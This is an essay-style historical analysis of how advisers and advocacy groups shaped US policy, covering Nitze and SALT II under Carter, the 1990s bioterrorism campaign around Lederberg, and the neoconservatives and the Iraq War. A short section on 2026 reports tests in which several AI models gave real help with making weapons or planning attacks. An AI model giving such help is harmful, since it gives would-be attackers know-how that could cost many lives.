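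Nitze had plenty of access, though little of it was friendly. He kept his security clearances, wrote to Carter and received no reply, and went to the White House with other critics in August 1977. Carter called it "an unpleasant meeting" in his diary. There is better evidence that officials used Nitze's ideas. Internal White House papers refer to "Paul Nitze's scenario" in connection with work on limited nuclear strikes, which would give a president choices other than surrender and the destruction of cities. According to the biography, the scenario prompted this work. But the officials were also carrying out a January 1974 directive on limited strikes, issued two years before Nitze published his argument, so they might well have done the work without him. Nitze lost on the decisions he cared about most. Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977 and signed SALT II in June 1979.

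### Carter's inner circle

An **inner circle** is the few advisers with direct and regular access to the person who decides. *Framing Foreign Policy Alternatives in the Inner Circle* (Garrison, 2001) compares how Brzezinski and Vance presented arms control to Carter. Both supported a treaty, but Vance portrayed the Soviet Union as a cautious rival with which the United States could make agreements on their merits, while Brzezinski portrayed it as an expanding power that used periods of good relations to gain ground. Garrison argues that each adviser stressed the advantages of his preferred option and played down its drawbacks, drawing on historical symbols, personal values and estimates of political risk.

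Such advisers have four main tactics, the first of which is to define the problem. Brzezinski spoke of an "arc of crisis" in south-west Asia that the Soviet Union could exploit, which presented several local upheavals as one contest with Moscow. How a problem is defined also affects which departments handle it. Da Vinha (2016), in *Selling the Arc of Crisis*, points out that calling something a crisis can remove most of the bureaucracy from the discussion.

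Advisers can also choose the order in which options appear. Platt gives an example in which the effect was probably unintended. In March 1977 the administration offered Moscow a treaty with deep cuts, and Moscow rejected it. Critics then judged every later proposal inadequate by comparison. A more modest proposal might have looked like progress if it had come first.

Another tactic is to control the paperwork and the meetings. Da Vinha describes research arguing that Brzezinski gained power by interpreting the departments' debates for Carter and keeping other views from him. Vance complained in his memoirs that summaries of meetings went to the president before the participants could check them.

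Finally, an adviser can link issues. Soviet and Cuban forces intervened in the war between Ethiopia and Somalia in the winter of 1977 to 1978. Brzezinski wanted Moscow to understand that this endangered SALT II, while Vance wanted to keep the treaty separate. If the two issues were linked, each Soviet move in Africa would also affect the debate over missiles.

### Manipulation and groupthink

The political scientist Zeev Maoz described such tactics in general terms in a 1990 article, *Framing the National Interest*. He defined **manipulation** as an attempt to structure a group's choice to make the result one wants more likely. Unlike persuasion, it does not require anyone else to change their mind.

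In an invented example, three advisers must choose whether to sign, renegotiate or abandon a treaty. They vote on two of the options, then vote between the winner and the third.

| Adviser | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sign | Renegotiate | Abandon |
| B | Renegotiate | Abandon | Sign |
| C | Abandon | Sign | Renegotiate |

Signing beats renegotiating by two votes to one, renegotiating beats abandoning, and abandoning beats signing, so the option the chair holds back from the first vote will win the second. A president doesn't have to count votes. In Carter's White House, the equivalent power belonged to whoever decided which options reached his desk.

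Groups can also go wrong through **groupthink**, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when members of a close-knit group want so much to agree that they stop tolerating dissent and keep their doubts to themselves. Garrison (2005) notes in *Making China Policy* that Janis used the idea to explain President Kennedy's decision to go ahead with the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba. The pressure to agree acts on every member, and nobody need intend the result, whereas manipulation requires some members to have a strategy and is most useful when the others disagree with them.

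Groupthink and manipulation should also leave different traces. Groupthink would show up as doubts that people wrote in their diaries but never raised in meetings. Signs of manipulation would include rewritten options, memoranda that a rival never saw, and meetings he wasn't invited to.

Groupthink does not describe Carter's inner circle well. Garrison portrays Carter as the hub of a wheel, with each adviser reporting to him separately, which made Vance and Brzezinski compete. Groupthink isn't needed to explain Team B, because its panellists largely agreed before they met.

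Da Vinha argues that Brzezinski pressed for a firmer policy from the administration's early days, when Carter was writing to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that he wanted better relations. If so, Brzezinski meets the test of priority, and he clearly had access. He also meets the test of uptake, because in January 1980 Carter declared that the United States would use force if necessary to stop an outside power from gaining control of the Persian Gulf. This was close to what the "arc of crisis" implied. But Carter had listened to Brzezinski for three years without going that far, and did so only after Iran's pro-American government fell and Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

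### Did Soviet conduct do the work?

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. Carter soon asked the Senate to put SALT II aside and Congress to provide more defence money. Many accounts therefore attribute the change in policy mainly to the invasion, which clearly explains the timing of Carter's request to the Senate.

Public support for the treaty had fallen sharply before then. In the NBC News and Associated Press polls that Platt cites, support fell from 72 percent in April 1979 to 43 percent in September, while opposition rose from 19 to 50 percent. Gallup found supporters ahead by three to one in March and a tie in September. Carter's defence policy had also begun to change. On 12 December, about two weeks before the invasion, he announced a plan to raise military spending by about 5 percent after inflation in the next budget, partly to win senators' votes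 for the treaty.

Earlier events may account for some of this decline, including the Soviet intervention in Africa and the uproar in the late summer of 1979 over a Soviet brigade in Cuba. Brzezinski said that SALT lay "buried in the sands of Ogaden", the region over which Ethiopia and Somalia had fought. But he had urged Carter to link SALT to the Soviet intervention there, so his remark partly describes the effect of his own advice.

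Platt blames the administration more than other writers do. It presented the treaty as a modest step towards a better one, which gave people little reason to fight for it. It took about eight months to answer a simple request from Senator John Glenn about whether the United States could detect Soviet cheating. Above all, it was slow to finish the treaty. Brzezinski later thought the Senate would probably have approved it if the two sides had finished eight to twelve months earlier.

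The influence of the Committee on the Present Danger is harder to assess. Platt describes a multi-million-dollar campaign against the treaty and thinks that the Committee and its allies influenced both the elite and the public. He also suspects that their arguments would have failed if the United States had still had clear nuclear superiority. Few ordinary voters can have followed Nitze's reasoning, since in January 1979 most Americans did not know which countries were taking part in the talks. The campaign more plausibly influenced senators. The best evidence for this is the Warnke vote, because it came before the fighting in Africa, the brigade in Cuba and the invasion. But many of the 40 senators who voted against Warnke were conservatives who would have opposed him anyway, and nobody knows how many votes the campaign added.

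Before the invasion, Nitze and his allies may have helped make the treaty's approval, once likely, doubtful, though delay and Soviet conduct also hurt its chances. After the invasion, the treaty would probably have failed even without Nitze. He and his allies probably had more influence on the next president than on the treaty. Ronald Reagan, a member of the Committee, quoted Nitze on Soviet ambitions during the 1980 campaign. But Reagan had criticised arms control before the Committee existed, so Nitze may have given him authority and arguments more than beliefs.

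### What the records leave out

The archives are useful for correcting participants' memories. Nitze later convinced himself that he had never told senators to vote against SALT II and had only wanted them to understand it, but his letters and speeches from 1979 show that he campaigned against it.

The archives are much less informative about motives and conversations. Bush's note on the ground rules shows that he agreed to the exercise but not why he allowed what Colby had resisted. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the change of administration in 1976 reports few papers on the handover at the National Security Council and no record of any meeting between Brzezinski and his predecessor, Brent Scowcroft. They may not have met, or nobody may have taken notes.

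This gap matters most for judging Brzezinski. He usually saw Carter every morning, often alone, and much of what he said then was never written down. Historians know him partly through memoranda he drafted himself, which tend to present his side of the argument more clearly than Vance's. Censors also removed passages on submarine detection from the public copy of Team B's report, so readers can follow how the panel reasoned from the absence of a detection system but can't see all the intelligence it had.

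## A documentary history: bioterrorism in the Clinton administration

When Bill Clinton became president in January 1993, few people in Washington expected terrorists to use biological weapons. By the time he left office, the White House and Congress treated such an attack as a leading threat, and the government was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year to prepare civilians for one. In *Terrorists and biological weapons* (2006), the historian of science Susan Wright traces this change using government documents, memoirs, press and television coverage, and interviews with nine participants. She wrote only a few years after the events, so she had to rely on people's recollections more than historians of the Carter administration do.

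### Two years of access without results

American officials in the 1980s worried mainly about Soviet biological weapons, but a few advisers were already thinking about terrorists using them. The most influential was Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who advised the Pentagon. In 1985 he chaired a group at the National Academy of Sciences that called terrorist use of biological weapons a significant threat. He later sat on the panel that advised Congress's Office of Technology Assessment on two reports about terrorism. The second, published in January 1992, included a proposal to protect civilians as well as troops, a task the armed forces had thought too difficult. Neither President George H. W. Bush nor Congress acted on the proposal.

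Lederberg had allies in the Clinton administration. Frank Young ran emergency preparedness for the Public Health Service and had known Lederberg for decades. Richard Danzig, the undersecretary of the navy, knew him from Stanford. Richard Clarke, on the National Security Council staff, chaired the committee that coordinated terrorism policy. They worked in different departments, so a shared belief explains their cooperation better than any one department's interest.

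In November 1993 Young held an exercise that simulated an anthrax attack on a subway, and concluded that civilian defences were "woefully inadequate". Danzig organised briefings at the Pentagon in 1994 and 1995, but senior officials there considered the danger hypothetical and gave other problems priority. For two years the group had the idea and good access but changed almost nothing.

### The Tokyo attack

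On 20 March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway and killed 12 people, or 13 by later counts. Investigators then learned that the sect had also tried to spread anthrax, a biological agent. Paul Pillar, then chief of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, told Wright that official interest in such weapons "just ballooned" after the attack.

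A month later, American extremists bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. That was 14 times the death toll in Tokyo, yet Lederberg's circle expected future terrorism to look like the Tokyo attack. In June Clinton issued a secret directive on terrorism that Clarke and his staff had drafted. Clarke added a passage saying that the government had no higher priority than being able to deal with terrorists who had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. He later recalled that nobody objected, though some thought the wording odd because terrorists mostly used bombs and guns.

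In July Young brought together about 400 officials to discuss the threat. One speaker, Bill Patrick, had helped develop American biological weapons before President Nixon renounced them in 1969. He told the officials that the question was "not if terrorists will use biological warfare, but when and where". Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar then held hearings on the sect, and in March 1996 their staff repeated Patrick's phrase as a finding.

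Congress still gave little money. It approved $42.6 million for local training and response teams in the 1997 budget, and John Sopko, Nunn's aide, recalled that "we could hardly get a dime". The Department of Health and Human Services had about $14 million for all its work on terrorism that year. Attention grew after the Tokyo attack, although Kingdon would have expected it to fade soon after a focusing event. The large increases in money came three years after the attack, so the attack alone does not explain them.

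### How the idea reached the president

In the second half of 1997, the group's view began to reach a mass audience. In August the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published an issue on biological weapons that Lederberg had helped to plan, in which he and Danzig called for larger programmes. In November William Cohen, the defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and asserted that the same amount of anthrax would kill half the people in Washington. That month Richard Preston published *The Cobra Event*, a thriller in which a scientist attacks New York with an engineered virus. Danzig had helped Preston gain access to people in the government, and Patrick and Young had advised him.

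In some of its figures, the group confused the number of lethal doses in a sample with the number of people an attacker could infect. Danzig told the 1995 meeting that a gram of anthrax could kill millions. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment had estimated that 100 kilograms, spread efficiently from an aircraft on a clear, calm night, could kill between one and three million people. That is 10 to 30 deaths per gram. At the same rate, Cohen's five pounds would kill between 23,000 and 68,000 people, far fewer than half the city's residents.

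At the end of December 1997, Clinton asked Craig Venter whether terrorists could engineer viruses. Venter, a scientist and entrepreneur who would soon start a company to sequence the human genome, said they could and recommended the novel. Clinton read it and asked officials about the plot, which John Hamre of the Pentagon called "theoretically plausible".

Clarke still thought most departments were indifferent. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, told him to frighten the cabinet as he had frightened Berger. In March 1998 Clarke put about 40 senior officials through a secret exercise in which an invented virus spread across California and the Southwest. He demanded to know what each department would do, and it soon became clear that the government had little idea. The exercise did not address whether anyone could make such a virus. This was manipulation in Maoz's sense, since Clarke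 arranged the discussion so that it covered only how the government would respond.

On 10 April seven experts briefed the president and his cabinet. Clarke and his aides had chosen them with advice from three of the seven, Lederberg, Young and Venter. Only Barbara Rosenberg, a biologist who campaigned for arms control, stressed strengthening the treaty that bans biological weapons. Young then drafted a report for the White House. He proposed spending about $100 million a year on civilian defence, but Lederberg insisted on at least five times as much. The experts finally asked for almost $2 billion over five years, including $420 million for a stockpile of antibiotics and vaccines.

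Clinton announced a stockpile and a research programme on 22 May, and he appointed Clarke national coordinator for counterterrorism. In June he asked Congress for about $300 million more. The health department's budget for bioterrorism rose from $15.9 million in fiscal year 1998 to $173.1 million in 1999. For 2000 the department asked for $235 million and Congress gave it $278 million, more than 17 times the 1998 figure. This was still about 3 percent of the $8.4 billion the government planned to spend on counterterrorism that year.

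Several of the experts had a financial interest in the subject. Venter pressed for federal support of gene sequencing, which was his business, and Thomas Monath's company wanted a contract to make smallpox vaccine. Lederberg and Young later joined the scientific board of a company, founded in May 1998, that worked with the army on an anthrax treatment. But Lederberg had warned since the 1960s that small nations and insurgents might use biological weapons. Jacobs asks whether a view came before the financial interest. Lederberg's did, which suggests he was sincere, but the question doesn't settle the matter for Venter or Monath.

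### From a rare crime to a weapon of mass destruction

Before 1995, police dealt with poisoners, health departments with outbreaks, and diplomats and the army with other states' biological weapons. The group's framing joined these into one problem in two ways.

Diplomats had used the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" since the 1940s for weapons that states should outlaw. Clinton administration officials applied it to terrorists, who usually lacked a state's money and laboratories. Pillar objected that the phrase confused a type of weapon with a number of deaths. Bombs could kill hundreds of people, while terrorists' past attacks with germs and chemicals had killed few or none. In 1999 a commission under James Gilmore, the governor of Virginia, avoided the phrase for much the same reason.

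The other was Lederberg's argument that natural epidemics and deliberate ones posed "essentially identical problems". If so, money spent on detecting and treating an attack would also improve public health, so it would not be wasted if no attack came. Others took up this view. A paper in the Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Biological Terrorism* project described public health and national security as merging over emerging diseases and bioterrorism. Donna Shalala, the health secretary, said in January 1999 that the government was integrating public health directly into national security for the first time. The argument also gave microbiologists and health officials a reason to support a security programme, and the American Society for Microbiology, with some 42,000 members, supported one.

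The new frame changed what researchers could get money for. Funding for research and development rose from $35 million in the 1999 budget to $112 million in the 2000 budget. Officials wanted new vaccines, detectors and treatments for the germs that armies had developed as weapons, few of which were common causes of illness. The seven experts also recommended secret research on modified germs that nobody was known to have made into weapons, so that defences would be ready.

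The promised benefit to public health was at best uneven. By 2004 the government had spent $14.5 billion on civilian biodefence, most of it after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2005 more than 700 biologists told the director of the National Institutes of Health in a letter that biodefence was drawing money away from research important to public health. Clinton's successor was mainly responsible for that shift, but he used a justification that Lederberg and his allies had supplied.

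### The dissent and the record behind it

Lederberg's side consisted largely of biologists, doctors and former weapons makers, who asked what a germ could do and how well Americans could withstand it. Their critics had mostly studied terrorists, and asked what terrorists had done and wanted to do.

Inside the government, Pillar did not dismiss the danger but thought the emphasis on it skewed priorities. He recalled that emergency exercises always seemed to involve chemical or biological weapons, never conventional ones. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, complained from 1997 that nobody had done a sound assessment of the threat to justify the spending. In 1999 it added that the health department had set its requirements with a group of only health and medical specialists.

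Outside the administration, Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation argued that a society's vulnerabilities are infinite, so a policy that starts from them has no natural limit. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control specialist, disagreed with Lederberg about the lesson of Aum Shinrikyo. The sect had about $1 billion in assets and some 20 scientists with graduate degrees, yet it failed to produce and spread an effective biological weapon, which Leitenberg took as evidence of how hard the task was.

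The best evidence on past attacks came from Seth Carus of the National Defense University. His *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998), which he revised until 2001, collected every public report he could find of somebody using, acquiring or threatening to use a biological agent in the twentieth century. According to Wright's summary, the motive was criminal in 82 of his 269 cases, and in another 113, mostly hoaxes, he could not tell criminals from terrorists. Carus found 54 alleged terrorist cases and could substantiate 27, including some in which a group had only made a threat or shown interest. Five of the 27 involved use or attempted use, and only one of these is known to have harmed anybody. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in salad bars in Oregon, making people ill but killing nobody.

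Carus did not side with the critics. He thought his cases showed that biological weapons are difficult to use, but also that some people had wanted to kill on a large scale with them. He also blamed the dismissive view for American intelligence's failure to notice Aum Shinrikyo before 1995. He concluded that bioterrorism is a "low probability, potentially high consequence event".

The warnings may also have created some of the activity that seemed to confirm them. According to Tucker's *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism*, the FBI used to open about a dozen investigations a year into chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but it opened 74 in 1997 and 181 in 1998. *Toxic Terror* (2000), a book of case studies edited by Tucker, reports one anthrax hoax in 1997 and more than 150 in 1998. The rise followed months of heavy publicity, which probably inspired many of the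 hoaxers, though the FBI may also have begun to record cases it would once have ignored.

A more serious example emerged in 2001, when a reporter obtained a computer that al-Qaeda had left behind in Kabul. It held an April 1999 letter in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them.

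### "Not if but when"

Patrick's phrase became the standard way to describe the threat. Michael Osterholm, a state health official, used a version of it on television in February 1998, and a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention official told the Senate in June that many experts agreed with it. In July 1999 Cohen used it in a newspaper article that the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* called the most alarming description of the danger yet.

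As a forecast, "not if but when" lacks a date and a scale. If the chance of an attack is 10 percent a year, an attack is more likely than not within seven years. If the chance is 1 percent, it takes about 70 years to reach the same odds. The phrase is equally true in both cases, though they call for very different budgets. It also can't be proved wrong, because supporters can always say that the attack is still to come. And if it refers to any biological attack, however small, it had already come true in Oregon.

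The critics' appeal to history also has a weakness, because a record without a catastrophic attack does not rule out a risk that any government would take seriously, especially when the technology is changing. If the chance of such an attack were 3 percent a year, a century without one would still happen about one time in 20, and the chance of one in the next ten years would be about 26 percent. Jenkins had argued for years that terrorists wanted publicity more than deaths, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 proved him wrong. Aum Shinrikyo's failure is stronger evidence than the low count because it shows what happened when a rich and determined group tried, though it is a single case.

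Weeks after the September attacks, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators, and five people died. This was the lethal biological attack that Lederberg's side had predicted. Some of the new money proved useful in the response. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had received part of it, and its laboratories tested more than 125,000 samples between October and December.

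In other respects the attack was closer to what one sceptic, Bruce Hoffman of RAND, had expected. In 1999 he had suggested that the most likely danger was a deliberately small attack that caused enormous fear. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher in the government's biodefence programme, had acted alone. He had died in 2008, before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his expertise and his anthrax from the kind of work that the warnings had encouraged, and he was neither a foreign terrorist nor an amateur with easily available materials.

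### Whether the group made the difference

Lederberg's group easily passes the test of priority, since he had named the threat ten years before Clinton first spoke of it publicly in June 1995. The group also had remarkable access. Clarke drafted the directives, and Lederberg helped choose the experts who briefed the president.

There is strong evidence that the administration took up these ideas. Clarke's passage went into the 1995 directive, and Clinton's speech of May 1998 included the stockpile and the research programme that the experts had proposed. An odd remark in that speech is close to conclusive evidence of their influence. While talking to naval graduates about terrorism, Clinton said that the Human Genome Project would be "very, very important", six weeks after Venter had made the case to him for gene sequencing.

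It is harder to say what would have happened without the group. According to Clarke, Clinton was already talking constantly in 1995 about terrorists attacking a city with such a weapon. Steven Simon, one of Clarke's aides, thought the president had made up his mind before the April meeting. Wright also points to conditions the group did not create, above all the general belief that hostile states such as Iraq would arm terrorists. Politicians feared blame as well. After al-Qaeda bombed the American embassy in Nairobi in August 1998, it emerged that the ambassador had asked for better security months earlier.

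On the other hand, the novel that so worried Clinton was partly the group's work. And Japan, where the 1995 attack took place, reacted far more mildly. Its government treated the attack as a crime, improved police and fire services, and did not even ban the sect. Japan differed from the United States in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The Clinton administration would probably have done something about bioterrorism after Tokyo anyway, but less and later, and with a smaller role for biomedical research. Lederberg's influence on the size of the request is particularly clear, because the experts might have proposed Young's lower figure without him.

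Wright's study is good evidence for the order of events, the sums of money, and who chose whom, since most of this comes from dated records. It is weaker on what changed people's minds. For the private meetings, she depends heavily on Clarke's memoir and on *Germs*, a book by three *New York Times* reporters that she considers one-sided. Both books make Clarke and the experts central to the story. She cites interviews with Simon, Pillar and Hoffman, among others, but none with Lederberg, Clarke or Clinton. The interviews she gives dates for took place in 2005 and 2006, after the search for weapons in Iraq had failed, when doubts about the 1990s warnings were easier to remember or voice. She had also written against the military use of biology for years.

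Another historian using the same papers might give more weight to the Soviet programme, whose enormous scale became public in 1998. *From Panic to Policy* (Mizrahi, 2014) records who testified to Congress about chemical and biological terrorism between 1995 and 2006, how often, and which ideas they stressed. Researchers can use this record to check some of Wright's claims, such as that the sceptics were marginal, without relying on one historian's choice of quotations.

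### The warning in 2026

AI developers are now among the most prominent people giving the warning. Peter Bergen notes in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, that terrorists have made only crude chemical weapons since 2001. Even the Islamic State, which once ruled more people than live in New York City, did little better. But he thinks AI and synthetic biology may now remove the barriers that stopped them. He cites tests in which the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen supplied information beyond what was publicly available, and a third of the models gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack.

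AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Two think tanks organised the letter, and several DNA manufacturers also signed it, as Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* reports. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had already introduced a screening bill in February, so the letter did not originate the proposal, though it may speed it up.

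Bergen takes the warning more seriously than earlier ones because it comes from industry leaders rather than politicians. This is a weak reason, because scientists and company heads also led the campaign of the 1990s. The executives' interests are mixed. A warning about a product's power can advertise it, and DNA sellers would pay most of the cost of screening, but the warning also invites regulation of AI.

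The test results are a better reason. In the 1990s the critics' best argument was that few people knew how to make and spread a biological weapon, and AI models can now supply some of that knowledge. Knowledge may not be enough, since Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and failed anyway. But the remedy costs much less than Lederberg's, so even a small reduction in a small risk could justify it. It would not have stopped Ivins, who already had anthrax in his laboratory.

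## Testing a group's influence by counterfactual: the 2003 Iraq War

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, partly because their leaders feared that its ruler, Saddam Hussein, would give terrorists the kinds of weapons that Lederberg's group had warned about. Inspectors later found no stockpiles of these weapons. Many people blame the war on the neoconservatives, a loose movement of American intellectuals and officials who wanted the United States to keep its military dominance and use it to spread democracy.

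Ahmad's *The Road to Iraq* (2014) makes this case through a social history of the movement. He argues that a group with a coherent ideology used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to overwhelm sceptical diplomats, generals and intelligence officials. According to Postel's *It Wasn't About Oil, and It Wasn't About the Free Market*, Ahmad also rejects the view that the war was about oil or free markets.

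The argument has five steps: the neoconservatives already wanted to overthrow Saddam before 2001, they held posts close to the decision, the September 11 attacks gave them an opportunity, the president adopted their policy, and he would not have gone to war without the neoconservatives.

### What they wanted and where they worked

In January 1998 the Project for the New American Century, a neoconservative campaign group, wrote to President Clinton urging him to remove Saddam instead of trying to contain him. Its 18 signatories included Donald Rumsfeld, who became George W. Bush's defence secretary, and Paul Wolfowitz, the former Team B adviser who became Rumsfeld's deputy (Kaufmann, 2004, *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*).

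Other politicians soon adopted part of the group's programme. Later in 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made removing Saddam official American policy but gave only $97 million, to Iraqi exiles. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, a review of twenty years of research, argues that a consensus for removing him formed across both parties during the 1990s. By 2001 many in Washington shared the group's goal, but few were willing to use American troops to achieve it.

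The group also had access to government. In *Ideology, Realpolitik, and US Foreign Policy* (2013), a symposium in which five political scientists debated the war's causes, John Ehrenberg notes that eight of the 24 people who signed the Project's founding statement in 1997 took influential posts under Bush. Other neoconservatives also joined the administration, including Douglas Feith at the Pentagon and John Bolton at the State Department.

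Whether these people had enough power to start a war depends on who counts as a neoconservative. Rumsfeld signed the 1998 letter, but Jane Cramer and Edward Duggan, whose work Stieb summarises, argue that he, Bush and Vice-President Dick Cheney cared about American dominance and had never shown much interest in democracy abroad. If the group includes Rumsfeld and Cheney, the claim that neoconservatives caused the war comes close to the claim that the Bush administration caused it. If the group is only Wolfowitz, Feith and their allies, the claim is more interesting, but none of them could order an invasion.

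### The opportunity and the remedy

Four days after the attacks, Wolfowitz advised Bush to invade Iraq. Bush attacked al-Qaeda and its Taliban hosts in Afghanistan instead, but soon ordered the armed forces to plan for a war with Iraq as well. The neoconservative writer Robert Kagan later gave an explanation that fits Kingdon's theory, saying that his side succeeded because it had a "ready-made approach" when the administration was looking for one.

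Iraq had not attacked the United States, so making it a target required an explanation. In a 2006 article that Stieb summarises, Andrew Flibbert argues that Wolfowitz, Feith and Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, provided one as policy entrepreneurs. They interpreted the September 11 attacks through their existing beliefs about America's role in the world, and argued that invading Iraq would disarm a tyrant, frighten other enemies and start to make the Middle East democratic.

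Some of the neoconservatives' colleagues needed persuading. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, had written in 2000 that Iraq could never use weapons of mass destruction, because the United States would destroy it in return. Flibbert concludes that invading Iraq would not have made sense without the neoconservatives' ideas. He explains well how officials came to see Iraq as part of the response to terrorism, but his account is weaker evidence that only the neoconservatives could have made that connection.

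The fourth step, that Bush adopted the group's remedy, is harder to establish. In September 2002 he asked the United Nations to send weapons inspectors back to Iraq and asked Congress for authority to use force, although Cheney and Wolfowitz opposed both moves. Some scholars therefore think the neoconservatives lost the argument. Ehrenberg replies that many neoconservatives could tolerate the United Nations as long as it served American power, and that the invasion they wanted took place.

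Historians disagree about whether the inspections were a real alternative to war. Melvyn Leffler, who interviewed many of the officials, thinks Bush was undecided until January 2003. Michael Mazarr thinks the administration had committed itself to Saddam's downfall by December 2001, before it formally decided on war. Stieb agrees with Mazarr because the administration doubted that inspections could work and set a standard that Iraq was almost certain to fail. If Leffler is right, Bush adopted the group's remedy only after trying inspections.

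### A President Gore

In *Explaining the Iraq War*, Frank Harvey (2011), a political scientist at Dalhousie University, disputes the fifth step. He reasons that if the war required a Bush administration with neoconservative aims, then a victory for Al Gore, who narrowly lost the 2000 election, would have prevented it. He therefore imagines Gore as president, keeps the rest of the world much as it was, and asks what Gore would have done at each decision.

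| Factor | In Harvey's counterfactual | His grounds |
|---|---|---|
| President | Gore replaces Bush | Gore had long taken a hard line on Iraq |
| Advisers | Gore's likely team replaces Bush's | In speeches and articles, they called Saddam a menace |
| 11 September attacks | The same | An assumption of the exercise |
| Intelligence on Iraq | Nearly the same | Iraq had had no inspectors since 1998, and the CIA director had served under Clinton too |
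| Congress and public | Still alarmed | Politicians in both parties had warned about Iraq for years |
| Saddam | Still evasive | He wanted Iran and Israel to think he was strong |

Gore had strong views on Iraq. In April 2000 he said, "We have made it our policy to see Saddam Hussein gone." In February 2002 he said America should deal with global problems alone if it had to. Harvey collected many such statements by Gore and his likely advisers.

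Harvey thinks Gore would have followed much the same path as Bush. Gore would have made Iraq a priority after Afghanistan and won support from Congress and the United Nations for new inspections. He would then have sent troops to make his threats credible. Saddam would have cooperated too little, and Gore would have had to choose between invading and backing down. Harvey attributes this to path dependence, in which each step makes it harder to turn back.

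Adeed Dawisha, an Iraq specialist who contributed to the symposium, finds this convincing, especially on Saddam. In interviews after his capture, Saddam said that he had to look strong to Iran and Israel. He had destroyed the records of his weapons along with the weapons, so he could not easily have proved that they were gone. He also told his advisers to let him interpret American policy, so nobody dared warn him that the Americans would invade.

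A path of five likely steps may be less likely than it looks. If each step has a 90 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of war is about 59 percent, and at 80 percent each it is about 33 percent. Harvey can answer that path dependence made the later steps almost certain. If only the first two steps were in doubt, at 80 percent each, the chance of war would be 64 percent. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether a president who had sent the troops could still have brought them home.

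### Objections to the counterfactual

Elizabeth Saunders argues in the symposium that Gore might not have taken the last step to war. Bush came to office opposed to "nation building", the use of American troops to rebuild other countries' institutions, while Gore defended it. Bush could therefore consider a short war, whereas Gore would probably have had to choose between a long occupation and no war, and might have decided the occupation would cost too much.

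Saunders also cites research suggesting that voters often forgive a president who backs down from a threat and explains why. Harvey thinks Gore would have sent a much larger force, perhaps 400,000 troops, and would have been reluctant to keep it waiting during long inspections. This is plausible, but if Gore had needed that many troops, he might never have sent them.

Stephen Walt, another contributor, objects to using Democrats' warnings about Iraq as evidence of what they would have done in power. Bush was very popular after the attacks, and his administration was campaigning for war, so Democrats had reason to sound tough. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum that published his review, Richard Ned Lebow thought Harvey had demolished the "neocon" thesis. But he made a similar objection, doubting that Gore would have faced the same public pressure, because the administration had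 done so much to create it.

Harvey (2012) answered Lebow in *Author's Response to H-Diplo*, before the symposium appeared. He agrees that a politician's statements cannot prove what that politician would do, but points out that officials in three administrations had described Iraq's weapons as a serious threat and that Clinton and Gore had bombed Iraq in 1998. He also says that no statement by Gore or his advisers suggests they would have avoided war.

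That last claim is too strong. In September 2002 Gore warned that the chaos after a quick victory in Iraq could endanger the United States far more than Saddam did. He was criticising Bush's lack of plans for the occupation, so he may still have favoured a better-prepared war. But this concern would have given him a reason to hesitate as president.

Harvey also cannot easily assume both that Gore would have had more allies than Bush and that Saddam would have behaved the same way. Bruce Gilley, who supports Harvey, emphasises that France repeatedly threatened to veto any UN resolution authorising war. Saddam's generals later said that these threats were the main reason he defied the inspectors. Harvey expects Gore to have been more popular abroad than Bush and so better able to win the Security Council's approval. If France had supported Gore's threats, Saddam might have believed them and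 cooperated fully.

Harvey's comparison also changes too much at once, because replacing Bush with Gore changes the president, his party and his whole team. The result is therefore better evidence about Bush than about the neoconservatives. Ehrenberg argues that a test of the neoconservatives' influence should remove them and keep Bush. Harvey's comparison also removes only the neoconservatives who held office. As Walt points out, William Kristol, Robert Kagan and others would still have campaigned for war from outside the government, so if Gore had invaded, they might have been part of the reason.

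Historians could instead imagine the Bush administration without Wolfowitz, Feith and Libby. It might still have gone to war. The political scientist Ahsan Butt, whose work Stieb discusses, quotes Rumsfeld saying on 11 September that the United States needed to "bomb something else" besides Afghanistan to show that it was strong. Rumsfeld and Cheney might well have chosen Iraq without help from their deputies. But fewer officials would have made the case for invading, and perhaps more inside the Pentagon would have opposed it.

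Even with a perfect counterfactual, Harvey's study can show at most that the neoconservatives were not necessary for the war. If one stone breaks a window a second before another would have, the first stone still broke it. Ehrenberg asks, similarly, whether a Gore war would mean that the neoconservatives played no important part in the actual war, and the answer is no. To find out what they did, historians still need to trace how the decisions were made.

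### Threat inflation and the marketplace of ideas

Part of that work is to explain how the administration persuaded other people. **Threat inflation** means describing a danger as greater than the evidence supports. Kaufmann gives four signs of it:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
- worst-case claims about one unrelated matter after another
- stricter standards for reassuring evidence than for alarming evidence
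- circular reasoning

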